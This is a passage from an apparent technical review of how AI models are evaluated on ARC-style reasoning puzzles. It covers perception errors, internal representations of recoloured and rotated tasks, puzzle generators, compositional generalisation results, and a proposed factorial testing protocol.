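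GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 8.05% to 20.13% (from 12 to 30 of 149 tasks) on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller and simpler ARC-style puzzles. It rose from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver decides whether a drawing belongs to a category. LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model, improved from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE, a test of which objects make a board light up. When LLaVA-1.5 worked from GPT-4o's descriptions, it reached 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o scored on its own.

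The ACRE result is the most persuasive, because LLaVA-1.5 did the final reasoning both times and only the descriptions changed. However, the instructions for writing the descriptions specified features that people would notice, such as objects and their shapes. In an ARC puzzle, choosing how to divide a grid into objects can be a large part of finding the rule. Writing the descriptions may therefore have involved some of the reasoning as well as the perception.

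Wang and colleagues also inspected GPT-4o's answers to 50 Mini-ARC tasks. Without separate descriptions, it failed 44, and they attributed 39 of the failures to perception and five to reasoning. With descriptions, it failed 37, and they attributed 24 to perception and 13 to reasoning. Reasoning errors probably rose because the descriptions exposed failures that the first count had hidden. The researchers assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, so if the model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading.

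These models are old, and the highest ARC scores do not depend on reading images. But language models can also misplace cells in text grids, so researchers who rotate text puzzles could ask models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. If the retention figure is based only on grids, a misplaced line counts as the same failure as a missed rule.

### Representations of recoloured and rotated tasks

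Researchers can also look for a rule in the numbers that a network computes internally. Haim and McNamee did this with DINOv3 and MAE, two networks trained on unlabelled pictures but not on ARC. Each network turns a picture into a list of numbers. Haim and McNamee subtracted the list for a puzzle's input grid from the list for its output grid and called the difference an intuition vector. If the vector captures the transformation, different grid pairs from the same task should have similar vectors.

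The experiment used 500 generated grid pairs for each of 794 tasks and assigned each pair to the task with the nearest average vector, leaving the pair itself out of the average. Random guessing would be right 0.13% of the time. The controls were raw pixels and untrained networks.

| Change | DINOv3 and MAE | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 29–44% |
| Recolour only the pair to classify | 58–60% | 14–28% |
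| Recolour every pair in its own way | 76–78% | 15–31% |
| Rotate or reflect pairs so that the pair to classify has an orientation missing from its task's other pairs | 84% | 25–33% |

The networks retained about two thirds of their accuracy when only the pair to classify had new colours, and nearly 90% when the reference pairs' colours were varied too. Much of the loss in the first case therefore came from the reference pairs keeping their usual colours. After rotation or reflection, the networks retained about 96% of their accuracy. They thus represented something about the transformation that did not depend on specific colours or orientation, although their vectors also carried information about particular colours.

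Perfect retention is impossible in this test because giving every pair its own colours makes "turn every 5 into a 3" indistinguishable from "turn every 5 into a 7". Some of the remaining loss therefore comes from tasks in which colour is part of the rule.

Telling tasks apart is also much easier than solving them. Haim and McNamee trained a separate network to produce output grids from a test input and an intuition vector. It solved 10.8% of 120 unseen ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 47.1% after training briefly on each task's demonstrations. The vector influenced the network's answers. Without that extra training, removing the vector made the network copy the test input 88% of the time, while using a vector from another task usually produced a different, wrong change.

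Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* that two versions of a solver can score similarly but have very different internal representations. They studied Vision ARC, which usually adjusts a task's numerical label and the rest of the network together during test-time training. They instead trained the label first, with the network fixed, and then the network, with the label fixed.

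The researchers gave the solver copies of tasks it had already learned. With the new method, the original task's label was among the five nearest to the copy's label in 86% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the usual method. Yet with two attempts, the new method solved 55.2% of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks and the usual method solved 53.8%, so the score does not show how a solver represents a rule. The usual method may store the rule elsewhere in the network, so an uninformative label does not prove that the solver lacks one.

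Deliège and colleagues found a limit to informative labels in a simpler experiment, where each task was to move a single cell. The solver could learn labels for new moves within the range of its training, but not for longer ones. The researchers could not find a label that combined a move of three cells with a move of one cell to make four.

A network can also contain information that it does not use. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' representations of ARC-style tasks cluster by type of transformation, but they note that this is only a correlation. Removing parts of a network gives more direct evidence of which information it uses. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, models chose between an image with the same pattern as two examples, such as small-large-small, and an image with the same objects in a different pattern. In several models, early layers grouped the images by object and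 later layers grouped them by pattern.

The researchers then disabled three attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the input, in Google's Gemma-4-26B. The model had chosen the matching pattern 100% of the time, but now did so only 50% of the time, the level of guessing. On 66 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, disabling these heads also lowered the share of correct cells more than disabling three random heads did. The heads therefore seem to contribute to solving ARC puzzles.

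However, when the altered model could reason step by step in the pattern test, it again chose the matching pattern 100% of the time. Written reasoning evidently gave it another way to reach the same answer. The leading models also reason at length before answering, so evidence about how a network answers directly may be of little use for understanding how these models solve ARC tasks.

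## Designs that separate a learned rule from a remembered pattern

A solver could be just as accurate when puzzles change colour and still fail on every rule missing from its training data. Researchers can check for this by testing it on new puzzles with a familiar rule, on new combinations of familiar rules, and on new rules. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 64.04% of one set of artificial puzzles when the demonstrations showed the complete rule, but 0.53% when they showed only the parts that the rule combines.

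### From a new surface to a new rule

A solver could store one program for each of the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, try every program on a puzzle in every colour scheme and orientation, and submit the output of the first one that reproduces the demonstrations. Recolouring and rotation would never lower its score on those 400 tasks. Each stored program would be the intended rule, so the solver would not be using shortcuts. But it could not solve a task whose rule is missing from its collection, so its unchanged score would not be evidence that it can work out a rule from examples.

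Tests that go beyond surface changes form a ladder, in which each step leaves the solver with less that it can reuse. The examples in this table are for a solver that has learned "move everything one cell to the right" and "turn everything green" as separate rules:

| Test | Example | What success would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new surface | The same objects in other colours | Dependence on the original colours |
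| New puzzle, same rule | Different objects that also move right | A stored answer grid |
| New combination of known rules | Objects move right and turn green | A fixed list of complete rules |
| New rule | Only objects with a hole remain | Reliance on rules practised in training |

Where a test belongs on the ladder depends on what the solver has already practised. Researchers know what a small network has practised when they trained it themselves, but they rarely know this for a general language model. New rules are also often harder, as they were when Nishat and colleagues moved their small models from familiar rules to ARC-AGI tasks.

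A solver should also respond when the rule itself changes. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* illustrates this with three ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In the first, separate coloured cells move down within their columns. The second adds a grey structure in the background, but the cells still move separately. In the third, connected cells move down together as one object. A solver that has learned the rule for separate cells should cope with the second task, but it would break up the connected object in the third unless it adapted.

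The three tasks also differ in other ways, so they illustrate the comparison but are not a controlled test of it. The paper reports no model results.

### Programs that generate puzzles

Testing a rule on new puzzles requires puzzles with known answers, which task generators provide. The main collections for ARC are Michael Hodel's re-ARC (2024), ARC-GEN (2025), and ARC-TGI (2026), by Jens Lehmann and colleagues.

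| Collection | Tasks covered | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| re-ARC | All 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | Highly varied puzzles, and a separate program that computes each output from its input |
| ARC-GEN | The same 400 and 500 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks | Puzzles close to the originals, including exact copies of the official examples |
| ARC-TGI | 215 ARC-AGI-1, 66 ARC-AGI-2 and 180 Mini-ARC tasks | Separate settings for what stays fixed within a task and what varies from grid to grid |

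Liu and colleagues compared re-ARC and ARC-GEN on the tasks that both cover. For the median task, re-ARC's puzzles had 216 different output sizes and 162 different sets of colours, while ARC-GEN's had 16 and 14. More variety tests the rule more stringently, but the puzzles can also vary in ways that the demonstrations don't show. *PotARCin* used re-ARC's generators as its broader ones, and models' programs nearly always failed on them.

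An ARC-TGI generator has three functions. One draws an input grid, another applies the rule to produce the output, and the last assembles the demonstrations and the test pair, rejecting ambiguous sets. In one task, coloured horizontal bars join into a stack. The number, length and colours of the bars vary from grid to grid, but the direction in which they join stays the same within a task, because the solver has to learn it from the demonstrations.

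With such settings, an experimenter can change one feature at a time. Here is the test input from the "keep the larger object" task, followed by three separate changes:

```
Base         New colours   Distractor   Larger grid
0 0 9 9 0    0 0 3 3 0     0 0 9 9 0    0 0 9 9 0 0 0
0 0 9 0 0    0 0 3 0 0     0 0 9 0 0    0 0 9 0 0 0 0
4 0 9 0 0    7 0 3 0 0     4 0 9 0 0    4 0 9 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 1    0 0 0 0 0 0 0

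0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The new colours again reveal when a solver is using the "keep the highest digit" shortcut. The distractor is fair only if a demonstration has shown what happens to a third object.

Adding a distractor can unintentionally change other parts of a puzzle, because generators make their choices from a sequence of random numbers. If placing the distractor uses two extra numbers, every later choice uses different numbers, and the new puzzle may have different shapes. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the complete scene and editing it, or by giving each feature its own random sequence.

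### ConceptARC at Scale

Mondorf and colleagues built a generator that creates new rules as well as new puzzles. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and published both in November 2026. The generator assembles each task from a layout that describes the scene, a selector that picks out objects or regions, and an action that changes them.

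For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around and inside it. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the result is an "inside and outside" task. Changing the selector to pick objects above a reference object makes this an "above and below" task with the same action. An experimenter could change one component while keeping the other two. But the main results group the tasks by concept, so they do not show how much each component lowers accuracy.

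Every task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The researchers reviewed all the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous demonstrations. An independent annotator then named each task's concept and matched the intended one in 96.75% of cases.

They tested eight open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, and trained two small networks, including Vision ARC, on the demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of test inputs solved for the three best language models and Vision ARC on selected concepts:

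| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-OSS-120B | Vision ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 16.7 |
| Extend to boundary | 80.7 | 76.9 | 69.6 | 33.0 |
| Above and below | 73.4 | 75.3 | 57.0 | 37.1 |
| Order | 40.3 | 28.3 | 16.1 | 0.1 |
| Same and different | 36.3 | 44.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| Count | 33.3 | 27.5 | 16.9 | 5.3 |
| All 16 concepts | 63.5 | 58.0 | 45.4 | 17.6 |

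The language models did best when the rule depended on position and worst when they had to compare or count objects. Across all eight, average accuracy was 31.18% on the new tasks and 54.39% on the original ConceptARC. The models may have seen the original tasks, which have been public since 2023, but the new tasks may also be harder. For instance, the new counting tasks require the solver to draw the count as bars or stripes over the input grid.

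The ten test inputs in each task show how reliably a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model, solved all ten on only 23.17% of tasks. This figure would have been about 63%, the model's average accuracy, if it had known each rule either perfectly or not at all, and about 1% if it had had an independent 63% chance of solving each input. The actual figure is between the two, so the model had some command of many rules but seldom applied one without error.

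A low rate of solving all ten inputs does not prove that the model had the wrong rule. A model that knows the rule but has an independent 10% chance of a slip on each grid would solve all ten only 35% of the time. Faulty tasks probably don't explain most of the failures, since at least one model solved all ten inputs for 68.88% of tasks.

*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the original ConceptARC for a solver that reasons in repeated internal steps instead of in words. With two attempts per test input, the solver got all three inputs right on 95 of the 160 tasks and only one or two right on 52. In case it was using the tasks' names or grouping as a hint, its developers replaced the names with meaningless labels and mixed the concepts within each batch. The solver got 374 of the 480 inputs right both with and without these changes.

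Vision ARC did much better with more demonstrations. With three per task, it solved 17.6% of test inputs and solved all ten on 2% of tasks. With 24, it solved 77.4% of the same inputs and all ten on 58.3% of tasks, more than any language model did with three demonstrations. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that networks may learn partial rules or shortcuts from three examples. The result supports this, since more examples rule out more competing explanations, but the network also had eight times as much training data overall.

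The researchers then examined whether the models represented tasks by their components. They gave Qwen3.5-27B the three demonstrations of a task and recorded its internal state at the end, averaging over eight sets of demonstrations. They compared each task's representation with those of two other tasks, one with the same action and one with a different action. If the action made no difference to the representation, the task with the same action would be closer half of the time.

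In the model's first layers, tasks with the same layout were closest together. In later layers, the action mattered most. At the strongest layer, the task with the same action was closer in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 64.5% for the concept, 62.5% for the layout and 57.7% for the selector. When the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, the figure for the action fell by 1.8 points, so visual similarity explains little of it. Vision ARC's task labels showed the same order, with 86.2% for the action.

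Both models thus represented the change made to objects more distinctly than the choice of which objects to change. This may be relevant to distractors, which mainly test that choice, but it is only a correlation.

### New combinations of known changes

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) tests whether models can combine changes they have seen separately. Each 10×10 grid contains one or two objects. An object's shape, colour and the presence of a particular neighbour can each trigger a change, such as a move, a rotation or a reflection. In one example, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip horizontally, and objects that share the grid with a grey diagonal grow upwards. A green L in the same grid as a grey diagonal must therefore move, flip and grow.

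In the few-example setting, three demonstrations show all three changes happening together, and the solver applies them to a new object. In the systematic setting, twelve demonstrations show only the parts, six with one change and six with two. The solver must then apply all three, a combination it has not seen. The triggers and changes differ between puzzles, so a solver cannot memorise them. The table shows exact-match accuracy on 8,546 test sets, with one attempt by each general model:

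| Model | Few-example setting | Systematic setting |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| ARChitects' model from 2024 (8 billion parameters) | 95.71% | 0.70%, or 78.20% with test-time training |
| Small network trained on such puzzles (5.7 million parameters) | 99.92% | 78.26% |

o3-mini's success with direct examples evidently did not carry over to new combinations. In more than 30% of its errors, it applied a single change instead of all three. But the systematic setting is harder in other ways too. The solver has to sort twelve demonstrations by trigger, with few examples of each, and realise that the effects add up. The general models in this comparison are also far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

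The small network had an advantage because it had trained on about 83,000 similar puzzle sets. It had already combined changes in this format, though not in the particular combinations used in the test. It also depended on the six demonstrations that showed two changes together. Averaged over four versions of the experiment, its accuracy was 86.73% with all twelve demonstrations and 21.01% without those six.

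*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compared program search with test-time training on simpler rules. The training set had 14 tasks, such as flipping the grid, shifting everything one cell to the right, or turning every object green. The test set had ten puzzles for each of seven rules built from the same operations, such as shifting everything right and then turning it green.

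Ouellette's own solver, GridCoder 2, builds a program step by step and examines the result of each step before choosing the next. The competing solver was a version of Omni-ARC, which came second in the 2024 ARC Prize competition and uses a language model with 500 million parameters. For a fair comparison, Ouellette first trained this model from scratch on the 14 tasks, leaving out any rotated or reflected copies that would reveal the test rules. Later versions restored what the original Omni-ARC had:

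| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| Omni-ARC from scratch, without revealing copies | 10% |
| Omni-ARC from scratch, with all copies | 36% |
| Omni-ARC with ordinary pretraining and all copies | 90% |
| The same, but without test-time training | 50% |

The copies helped because a reflection can turn one rule into another. If a solver has trained on shifting to the right, mirroring those examples teaches it to shift to the left, which was one of the seven test rules:

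```
Shift to the right     The same pair mirrored
0 5 0    0 0 5         0 5 0    5 0 0
```

With rotated and reflected copies of training tasks, Omni-ARC's success on this rule rose from 0% to 90%. On "flip horizontally, then shift to the right", it rose from 10% to 70%, because a rotated copy of another training task uses the same rule. Such copies can therefore familiarise a model with rules that were meant to be new in the test.

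Ouellette found no substantial evidence that test-time training teaches new rules, and concludes that it mainly brings out what a model learned earlier. The 10% result supports this for a network trained from scratch. For the pretrained model, test-time training raised success on one difficult combination from 0% to 90%, but nobody knows whether pretraining had included similar operations. The result for the ARChitects' model on *Compositional-ARC* is equally ambiguous, because the model had trained on many kinds of ARC-style puzzle before test-time training raised its accuracy to 78.20%.

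GridCoder 2's result is also limited because its programming language already contained the necessary operations and could not represent objects. The language could express only 18 of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, of which GridCoder 2 solved 15. Skill at recombining known operations helps little when a new rule needs operations that the solver lacks.

### New rules

*PotARCin* also adds 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, each with the same five exercises. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed all five exercises on 21% to 58% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but on only 1% to 8% of the new ones.

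Familiarity with the public tasks may explain part of this gap, but the researchers consider the new tasks harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. They kept a task if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, which does not provide enough human data to match the two sets for difficulty.

The exercises also show that a model can formulate a rule and then not follow it. When a model's program solved a public task's demonstrations and test but the model gave a wrong answer in another exercise, the program's output matched that answer only 21.1% of the time. Most of these errors therefore did not come from applying the program's rule. However, each exercise took place in a separate conversation, so the model may have arrived at a different rule each time.

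### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation of a solver's results predicts a different pattern across the tests. The table shows how accuracy should change if a single explanation were true and the new puzzles were otherwise equally hard:

| Explanation | Permuted digits | Quarter turn | Distractor | Larger grid | New puzzle, same rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the intended rule | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
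| Uses the order of the digits | Losses and gains | Same | Depends on its digit | Same | Losses and gains | Same, if coincidences are as common |
| Remembers the task's answer | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Has trained-in invariance to colour and orientation | Same | Same | May fall | May fall | May fall | May fall |
| Knows the rule but misreads or miswrites long grids | Same | Losses and gains | About the same | Falls | Same | Same |

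Permuting a puzzle's digits or rotating it a quarter turn would not expose a solver that relies on memory and has been trained to ignore such changes. New puzzles with the same rule would expose a solver that had only remembered the answers. The imaginary solver with 400 stored programs could still solve those, so exposing it would require puzzles with new rules.

Adding a distractor to a puzzle exposes a remembered answer only if the distractor appears in the correct output. It does when the rule is "recolour the largest object", but the rule "keep the largest object" removes the distractor, so the remembered answer is still correct.

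A drop in scores on larger grids fits two of the explanations. Researchers can tell them apart by providing help with perception, such as the image descriptions that Wang and colleagues used or a list of objects for text puzzles.

### A protocol for testing all the changes together

No published study seems to apply recolouring, rotation and distractors to the same ARC tasks and report how much of its original score a model retains after each change. Existing results come from different models and puzzles, so they do not show which change affects a given model most.

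A factorial design tests every combination of the changes, so it can show whether two changes together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Each task has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, with or without new colours, a quarter turn and a distractor. Suppose a model solves 90% of unchanged puzzles, 86% with new colours and 80% with a distractor. If the effects simply added up, it would solve 76% with both. A result of 60% would suggest that the model had been using the familiar colours to tell which object was irrelevant.

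The design is also efficient. Suppose 20% of a model's results flip between identical runs, about the rate for GPT-5.4 in *PotARCin*. With 400 tasks and one attempt at each version, this noise gives a single comparison between original and new colours a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. The eight versions provide four such comparisons per task, and averaging them reduces the margin to about 2.2 points if the noise in each is independent.

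A full protocol could have six steps:

1. **Write new tasks with generators and keep them unpublished.** Testing a model through a company's servers reveals the tasks to that company, whereas open-weight models can run on the experimenter's own computers. Adding public tasks of matched difficulty would show how much familiarity matters.
2. **Create the eight versions of each task.** Colour and orientation change in every grid of the task. All versions include a demonstration that shows how to treat extra objects, so that only the distractor in the test input differs.
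3. **Add controls.** Some versions should have a larger grid with only plain background, to measure the effect of length. Others should replace the digits with symbols, for comparison with permuted digits. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* also recommends versions in which the rule itself changes, and writing down the expected response to every change before running the models.
4. **Test people on every version.** Each person should see only one version of a task. Existing human checks are too small for this purpose. Chollet and colleagues report that two people tested the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task.
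5. **Run every version at least twice, including the unchanged one.** The number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the tools must be the same throughout. If the solver votes over transformed copies, the experimenter should save the individual answers as well.
6. **Publish the result of every attempt.** Readers can then calculate paired retention and flip rates, and check whether wrong grids match a particular shortcut. With 400 tasks, eight versions and two runs, this means 6,400 answers per model before the controls.
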